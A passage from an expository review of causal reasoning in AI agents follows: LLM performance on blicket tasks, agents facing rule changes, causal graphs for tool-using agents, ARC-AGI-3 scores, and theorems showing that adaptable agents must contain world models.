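| Object 1 | On | Off |
| Object 2 | On | Off |
| Object 3 | Off | Off |
| Object 4 | Off | Off |
| Explanations left | 1 | 13 |

The four tests leave one explanation under the disjunctive rule but 13 under the conjunctive rule, including two in which no object works. The difficulty comes from the natural habit of testing one thing at a time, not from the conjunctive rule itself. A person who ran four tests of three objects each, leaving out a different object each time, would find that the machine stays off only when object 1 or object 2 is left out. Those results leave just one explanation.

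*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on the task. The agents reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for both was equally strong. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting strategies, and performance fell further as tasks became more complex. The bias was smaller when the model had to list possible explanations and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

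Adults have a similar bias, and GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' inferences were more like adults' than children's. In earlier studies, young children accepted conjunctive rules more readily than adults did. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who explored for themselves took about as many actions under the conjunctive rule (12.45 on average) as under the disjunctive one (12.39).

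Those earlier studies showed adults a fixed set of evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults choose their own tests, with 51 adults per rule. They also gave six language models the same task 24 times per rule. The table shows how often each identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets.

| Participant | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
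|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Every model did worse under the conjunctive rule, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the conjunctive rule, it used an average of 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stayed below the top human performers, but no model could have beaten this group, which they define as people who got everything right. The models' percentages are also less precise than 24 trials would suggest, because the trials were six arrangements repeated four times.

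Another 102 adults watched the tests that the first group had chosen. Under the conjunctive rule, 45% of those who watched identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so choosing tests probably helps because people choose them to answer questions they already have in mind.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may have picked up the disjunctive bias from human text. If so, they have not picked up every human bias about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested judgements about two independent causes of the same effect. For example, learning that it rained makes a sprinkler a less likely explanation for wet grass. Most models made this adjustment strongly, while people made it only weakly.

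### When the machine's rule changes

In the standard blicket task, the possible rules stay fixed throughout, so an agent learns little about how to cope with a new kind of rule. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) at the company Amigo AI changed the machine's rule partway through. They compared a plain agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two that had extra structure.

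One extra part guided the agent through exploring single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and checking the answer. The other was a monitor that looked for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working. When it found them, it alerted the agent to a possible rule change and added a stage for investigating it. The guided stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor mainly stopped agents from committing to an outdated rule.

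The monitor worked because its designers had anticipated a change of rule. As with KataGo's rule settings, they had to list the possible changes in advance. They also anticipated machines that respond to the order of the objects or switch on only some of the time, and wrote monitors for them, but the added structure brought no reliable benefit in either case.

Real experiments are messier than tests with a blicket machine. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces games in which language-model agents face hidden confounders, measurement error and biased samples, because existing benchmarks for AI scientists did not explicitly include these problems.

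### Giving language-model agents a causal graph

Language-model agents increasingly work with several connected tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested whether a graph of the links between such tools helps an agent act. Their system, CausalCompose, builds the graph from records of earlier actions and the changes that followed them.

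The table compares agents with no causal graph, agents with a graph discovered from records, and agents with the true graph. Those without a graph either had no world model or predicted what happens next from recorded sequences. Figures are success rates, except in ScienceWorld, where they are game scores.

| Environment | No world model | Sequence predictions, no graph | Discovered graph | True graph |
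|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 41.8% | 37.3% | 49.6% | 42.5% |
| τ-bench, shop customer service | 38.1% | 33.3% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 18.2% | 33.3% | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| APIBank (software tools) | not reported | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | not reported | 14.8 | 17.7 | not reported |

Agents using the discovered graph did better than those using sequence predictions in every environment. Agents using the true graph did too wherever the researchers reported their results, except on airline tasks, where they did worse. In three environments, the true graph helped less than the discovered one, probably because CausalCompose does more than supply a graph. It can also check whether an action's prerequisites hold, have the agent revise unsuitable actions, and compare results with predictions. When the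 researchers highlighted the current goal for agents with the true graph, without changing the graph, success on a set of τ-bench tasks rose from 45% to 75%.

Some of the differences are also small. Many of the τ-bench figures are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that those tests used 21 tasks. If so, the true graph's loss on airline tasks amounts to two tasks. The agent with the true graph succeeded in 57 of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, and the agent without a world model succeeded in 56. Song and Cai advise against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

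Their simulations test the theory more directly. They prove that, in a simple linear system, hidden confounding adds at least this much squared error when an agent intervenes:

extra error ≥ (strength of confounding × shift caused by the intervention)²

Raising the confounding strength from 0 to 1 increased the sequence predictor's error from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at about 0.040.

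Discovering a causal graph is harder than using a correct one. The formal version of the method adds a link after a single apparent response. Song and Cai prove that enough trials will probably reveal every true link, but they don't prove that the method will avoid false ones. The method also treats an agent's own actions as interventions, although the agent may have chosen them for reasons that also affect the outcome.

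### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 original games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark, the games reward learning on the spot, efficient exploration and setting one's own goals. The Decoder reported at the launch that 25 of the games were public. ARC Prize withholds the rest for testing.

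At the release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it keeps from earlier steps.

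According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparison with other models. The same model produced both scores on the same day, so the 37-point gap reflects how well the system retained what it had learned. A low score can therefore mean that an agent forgot the results of its experiments rather than that it couldn't discover the rules.

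A high score on unseen games is good evidence that an agent can learn what its actions do and use that knowledge to reach a goal. An agent is unlikely to have memorised solutions to games that ARC Prize withheld, though familiarity with other games may help it guess what a key or a door is for.

But a player, like the agent at the gate, can win without learning causes that the game doesn't test. The score also doesn't show whether the player experimented carefully or guessed luckily, or whether it could predict the effect of an action it had not tried.

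Some agents leave better evidence of the rules they have learned. "The Duck", a small language model from Tufa Labs that won ARC Prize's first milestone competition, plays by writing and running Python code. If such an agent writes a game's rules as a program, researchers can compare the program with the real rules, including for actions the agent never took. They could also run the rule-change test suggested for MuZero and see which parts of the program the agent rewrites.

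## Proofs that adaptable agents must have learned a model

Experiments can show that a particular agent has learned a model of its environment, but not that every reliable agent needs one. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can emerge without such models, because an agent can keep observing the world instead. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls, but Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem only establishes that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that always does the same thing meets this condition without containing any information about the system.

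Two newer theorems from Google DeepMind give more substantial guarantees. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must decide well in many altered versions of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that must achieve many goals in one environment. Both theorems show that if the agent does well enough, an outsider can work out a model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone.

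### Low regret after every change

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. An intervention then changes the environment, and the agent has to decide again. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy.

The theorem covers interventions that alter a variable without reference to any other, such as fixing its value, shifting it by a set amount or swapping "on" and "off". It also covers mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The proof makes four main assumptions:

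- *Known shifts.* The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't practise in the changed environment. This is easier than coping with an unknown change, so anything an agent must know for this task it must also know for the harder one.
- *No influence on the environment.* The decision affects the utility but not the other variables that determine it. Forecasting another car's path can fit this description, but driving a car or playing Go does not.
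- *Relevance.* No single decision is best in every environment. Otherwise an agent could succeed by always making that decision.
- *Almost all environments.* The theorem fails for some finely balanced cases. For example, suppose the utility depends on the average of Y, and X changes only how widely Y varies. An agent could then ignore X without any loss. An environment drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being such a case.

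If the agent has no regret after any of these changes, its decisions determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision after any such change.

### Where the best decision flips

This invented example adapts one of Richens and Everitt's. A doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have an infection, an inflammation, both or neither. Nobody can observe either illness directly. Withholding the drug is worth 0, and the table shows the net benefit of giving it.

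| | No inflammation | Inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| No infection | −4 | 1 |
| Infection | 0 | 5 |

An outsider who knows this table but sees only the doctor's decisions wants to find out whether one illness causes the other. The outsider can switch either illness on or off, which is possible in a simulation but not with real patients.

First, the outsider gives every patient an infection, written do(Infection = yes). The doctor gives the drug, which shows only that its average benefit is positive. To find the exact benefit, the outsider mixes these patients with others who have neither illness, for whom the drug is harmful. The doctor knows the proportions but can't tell the groups apart. When nearly all the patients come from the infected group, the doctor gives the drug, and when few of them do, the doctor withholds it. The decision flips when the infected group makes up half the total.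 At that point, giving and withholding must be equally good:

0.5 × B + 0.5 × (−4) = 0

B, the average benefit in the infected group, is therefore 4. Infected patients gain 5 if they also have inflammation and 0 if they don't, so 80% of them must have it.

The outsider repeats this for the other three interventions. When the doctor would otherwise withhold the drug, the outsider mixes in patients who have both illnesses.

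| Intervention | Share of this group at the flip | Average benefit | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection on | 50% | 4 | 80% have inflammation |
| Infection off | 62.5% | −3 | 20% have inflammation |
| Inflammation on | 57.1% | 3 | 50% have an infection |
| Inflammation off | 71.4% | −2 | 50% have an infection |

Infection causes inflammation, because switching the infection on or off changes how common inflammation is, while switching the inflammation has no effect on infection. Ordinary patient records could not be used to determine this. Without any intervention, 40% of patients would have both illnesses, 40% neither, 10% only an infection and 10% only inflammation, and these figures are equally consistent with either direction of causation.

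When there are more variables, the proof fixes all but a few of them at a time. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes.

### Imperfect agents and 1,000 random environments

A doctor with some regret may switch too early or too late. If the regret can be as high as 0.4 on the scale of the benefit table, the first flip could come anywhere between 45% and 55%. The outsider's estimate of 80% could then be anything from 65% to 98%, and the estimate of 20% anything from 6% to 32%. These ranges don't overlap, so the outsider would still find the causal link. If the regret is at most 0.04, the range for the 80% estimate narrows to between 78% and 82%.

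Richens and Everitt prove that when an agent's regret is small, the errors in the causal model recovered from its decisions grow in proportion to that regret. Their method may miss weak causal links, but it will not add links that don't exist.

They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden on-off variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference, before any intervention, in expected utility between the two decisions. The method still identified the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

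The program in this test calculated the best decision for each agent and chose at random whenever the regret limit allowed either option. No agent was trained, so the simulation supports the method of extracting a model but gives no evidence about how often trained agents adapt well enough for the theorem to apply.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues drop the requirement that decisions have no effect on the environment. Their agent moves through a finite set of states and can eventually reach any state from any other. It sees the full state, and the transition probabilities stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

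An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

To see how goals can reveal a probability, imagine a robot pushing a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. An outsider who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

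- Beep first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Flash a light first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Its first action shows which one it chose. The outsider raises k from 0 one step at a time. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7. Richens and colleagues then estimate the probability as (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 65%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates between 55% and 75%.

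More attempts make the estimate more precise. Testing N attempts takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, because the robot has to return to the door and push it each time. For a transition with true probability P, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate for goals up to depth 2,001 still reveals P to within 0.05.

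The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 could be slightly more than 0.01, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn such transitions, which could matter a great deal if the event is an accident.

### Recovering a model from 20 states

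Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents with each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities for some of these amounts at three goal depths.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
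| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition. The method still worked fairly well because their average performance was good. Going beyond depth 50 helped little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees about 100 examples of each combination of state and action. If each combination had five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities by counting would give a typical error of about 0.03.

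However, these agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, so the researchers already knew there was a model to find. They recovered it from the agents' decisions alone, which is a fair test of their method, but a stronger demonstration would use agents trained without an explicit model, such as the Sokoban networks.

The theorem also requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly for every one-step goal without its decisions revealing any transition probability. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp. Pressing either is the best choice whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent doesn't need to know it.

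### New goals and new environments

The two theorems concern different kinds of adaptability, which require different knowledge. In the earlier example, pressing a button lights a lamp and opens a gate. The gate responds to the button itself in world A and to the lamp's light in world B. Suppose the agent can't touch the bulb, and the lamp and gate respond within the same time step.

Pressing the button then has the same results in both worlds, so an agent could achieve every goal involving the lamp and the gate without knowing which world it is in. If the bulb burns out, though, the button still opens the gate in world A but not in world B. To decide whether to press the button or look for another way through, the agent needs to know how the lamp and gate are connected.

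Richens and colleagues make the same argument for any two variables that change at the same time. The transition probabilities are almost always consistent with either variable causing the other. The researchers conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

| | New environments | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| What the decisions reveal | How the variables influence one another | How likely each next state is after each action |
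| Can decisions affect the environment? | No | Yes |
| Must the agent see the full state? | No | Yes |
| Main condition | Low regret after every covered intervention | Success at goals with many steps |

This difference matters for testing robots. Giving a robot hundreds of new goal pictures in the same laboratory could show that it predicts the effects of its movements well, but would be poor evidence that it could cope with a slippery floor or a heavier cup, because those change how its movements produce their effects.

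### Extensions to other agents

Richens and Everitt assume that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most of the planners in earlier sections, including those for games, treatment and driving. They expected the theorem to hold without this assumption, because it mainly simplifies the proof, but they did not prove this. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, addresses mediation, where a decision influences the utility through its effects on the environment.

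*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to environments that hide part of their state and to policies that choose actions probabilistically. Cifuentes criticises the theorem's original assumptions for ruling out both cases, which are common in practice.

For randomised policies, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5, because a robot facing the sticky door could have a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. If it tossed a coin to choose between the two alternatives, it would succeed half the time, whatever the door's true probability. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this is always at least half the best possible success rate.

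Below that limit, the outsider can still recover the transition probabilities, but the guarantee is weaker. With N attempts, Cifuentes proves that

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L / (3N) + 1 / N

where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)). For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives a maximum error of about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201. The corresponding limits for policies without randomness were 0.105 and 0.053.

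Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be able to achieve. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for every goal up to a given depth, and the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. With two possible subgoals at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences, and any set of sequences can form a goal, which gives about 2¹⁰²⁴ goals. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small subset of these, but each of those goals can have a huge number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes proves a version in which every goal has only two. The number of goals then grows exponentially with depth, which is far slower, but at large depths there are still too many to test them all.

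### What success and failure can prove

Both theorems show that an adaptable agent must have learned a model. An agent without an accurate model must therefore fail at some of the changes or goals the theorems cover, but an agent that fails may still have an accurate model. For example, the taxi network trained on random walks had an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes lost track of its position. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent could learn a good model and then plan badly with it, in which case their method might not recover the model.

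KataGo loses to the ring attack, so its regret is high against some opponents, and the theorem can't establish that it has a causal understanding of captures. The losses don't prove that it lacks one, either. Evidence either way has to come from its network and the pattern of its mistakes.

Success is also hard to establish, because the theorems require good performance across a very large set of conditions. An intervention can leave each on-off variable alone, swap its values, fix it on or fix it off, so ten variables allow 4¹⁰ (more than a million) combined interventions, before counting mixtures. A benchmark that tests 20 of them could miss the ones the agent handles badly. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't specify how much.

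An agent that meets the conditions may also not use its model. Suppose somebody listed the doctor's decision for every possible mixture of patients. A program that looked up answers in this list would make the same decisions as the doctor, so an outsider could extract the same causal graph from them. But no part of the program would represent infection or inflammation, and it would do no causal reasoning. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

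A list like this would be impossibly long for most real environments, so a practical agent probably needs something more compact. That is a reasonable argument for an internal model, but it depends on the agent having limited memory, which neither theorem assumes.

### What training data can support

Richens and Everitt's theorem also implies that an agent can make low-regret decisions after every change only if its training data contain enough information to identify the causal model, or its learning method adds correct assumptions. The records of infection and inflammation fit both directions of causation, so no method using them alone could guarantee good decisions after every intervention, however large its network or however many patients it learned from.

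An agent can learn the missing causal information from data collected in the changed environment, even if the data doesn't include the correct answers. If the number of inflamed patients falls after doctors cure their infections, the agent can infer that infection was causing the inflammation. The agents that experiment on a new causal graph or an unfamiliar game learn from this kind of data, so they don't need to know the causes before the change. But a sepsis planner or a driverless car often has to make a good decision before it can collect such data.

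The paper also warns that a strong incentive to learn a causal model doesn't ensure that training will produce one. Rewarding an agent in many varied environments favours a causal model because the agent can't do well in all of them without one. But training may still produce an agent that does well in most of them and badly in the rest.

### Is evidence from edited networks circular?

Richens and colleagues object to how researchers identify world models inside networks. In the Sokoban, chess and taxi studies, researchers edited a network's internal activity and checked whether its actions changed to match. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring an agent to respond consistently to such edits amounts to assuming that it adapts well to interventions. By the earlier theorem, such an agent already has a causal model, so using its consistency to prove that it has a world model risks assuming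 the conclusion.

This is not a serious problem, because the researchers measured whether the networks responded consistently rather than assuming they would. The edits often failed, including most of those that Taufeeque and colleagues made to the Sokoban agent's own direction, so the test is not circular.

The objection is stronger when an edit fails, because a network may represent its environment correctly but be unable to act sensibly on the edited state. Researchers then need other evidence, such as whether the network acts sensibly when the real environment changes in the same way.

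Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using only the agent's decisions, but their proof is open to a similar complaint, because the goals it uses are close to direct questions about probabilities. An agent that always bets correctly on whether a door will open more than seven times in ten must, almost by definition, contain information about how often the door opens. Surprisingly, though, a few types of navigation goal are enough to recover the whole transition model.

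An agent may need to learn much less to do everyday tasks. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. To choose well, the robot only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed, and a rough comparison is usually enough. They leave it to future work to find other sets of simple tasks that would require an agent to learn a full model.
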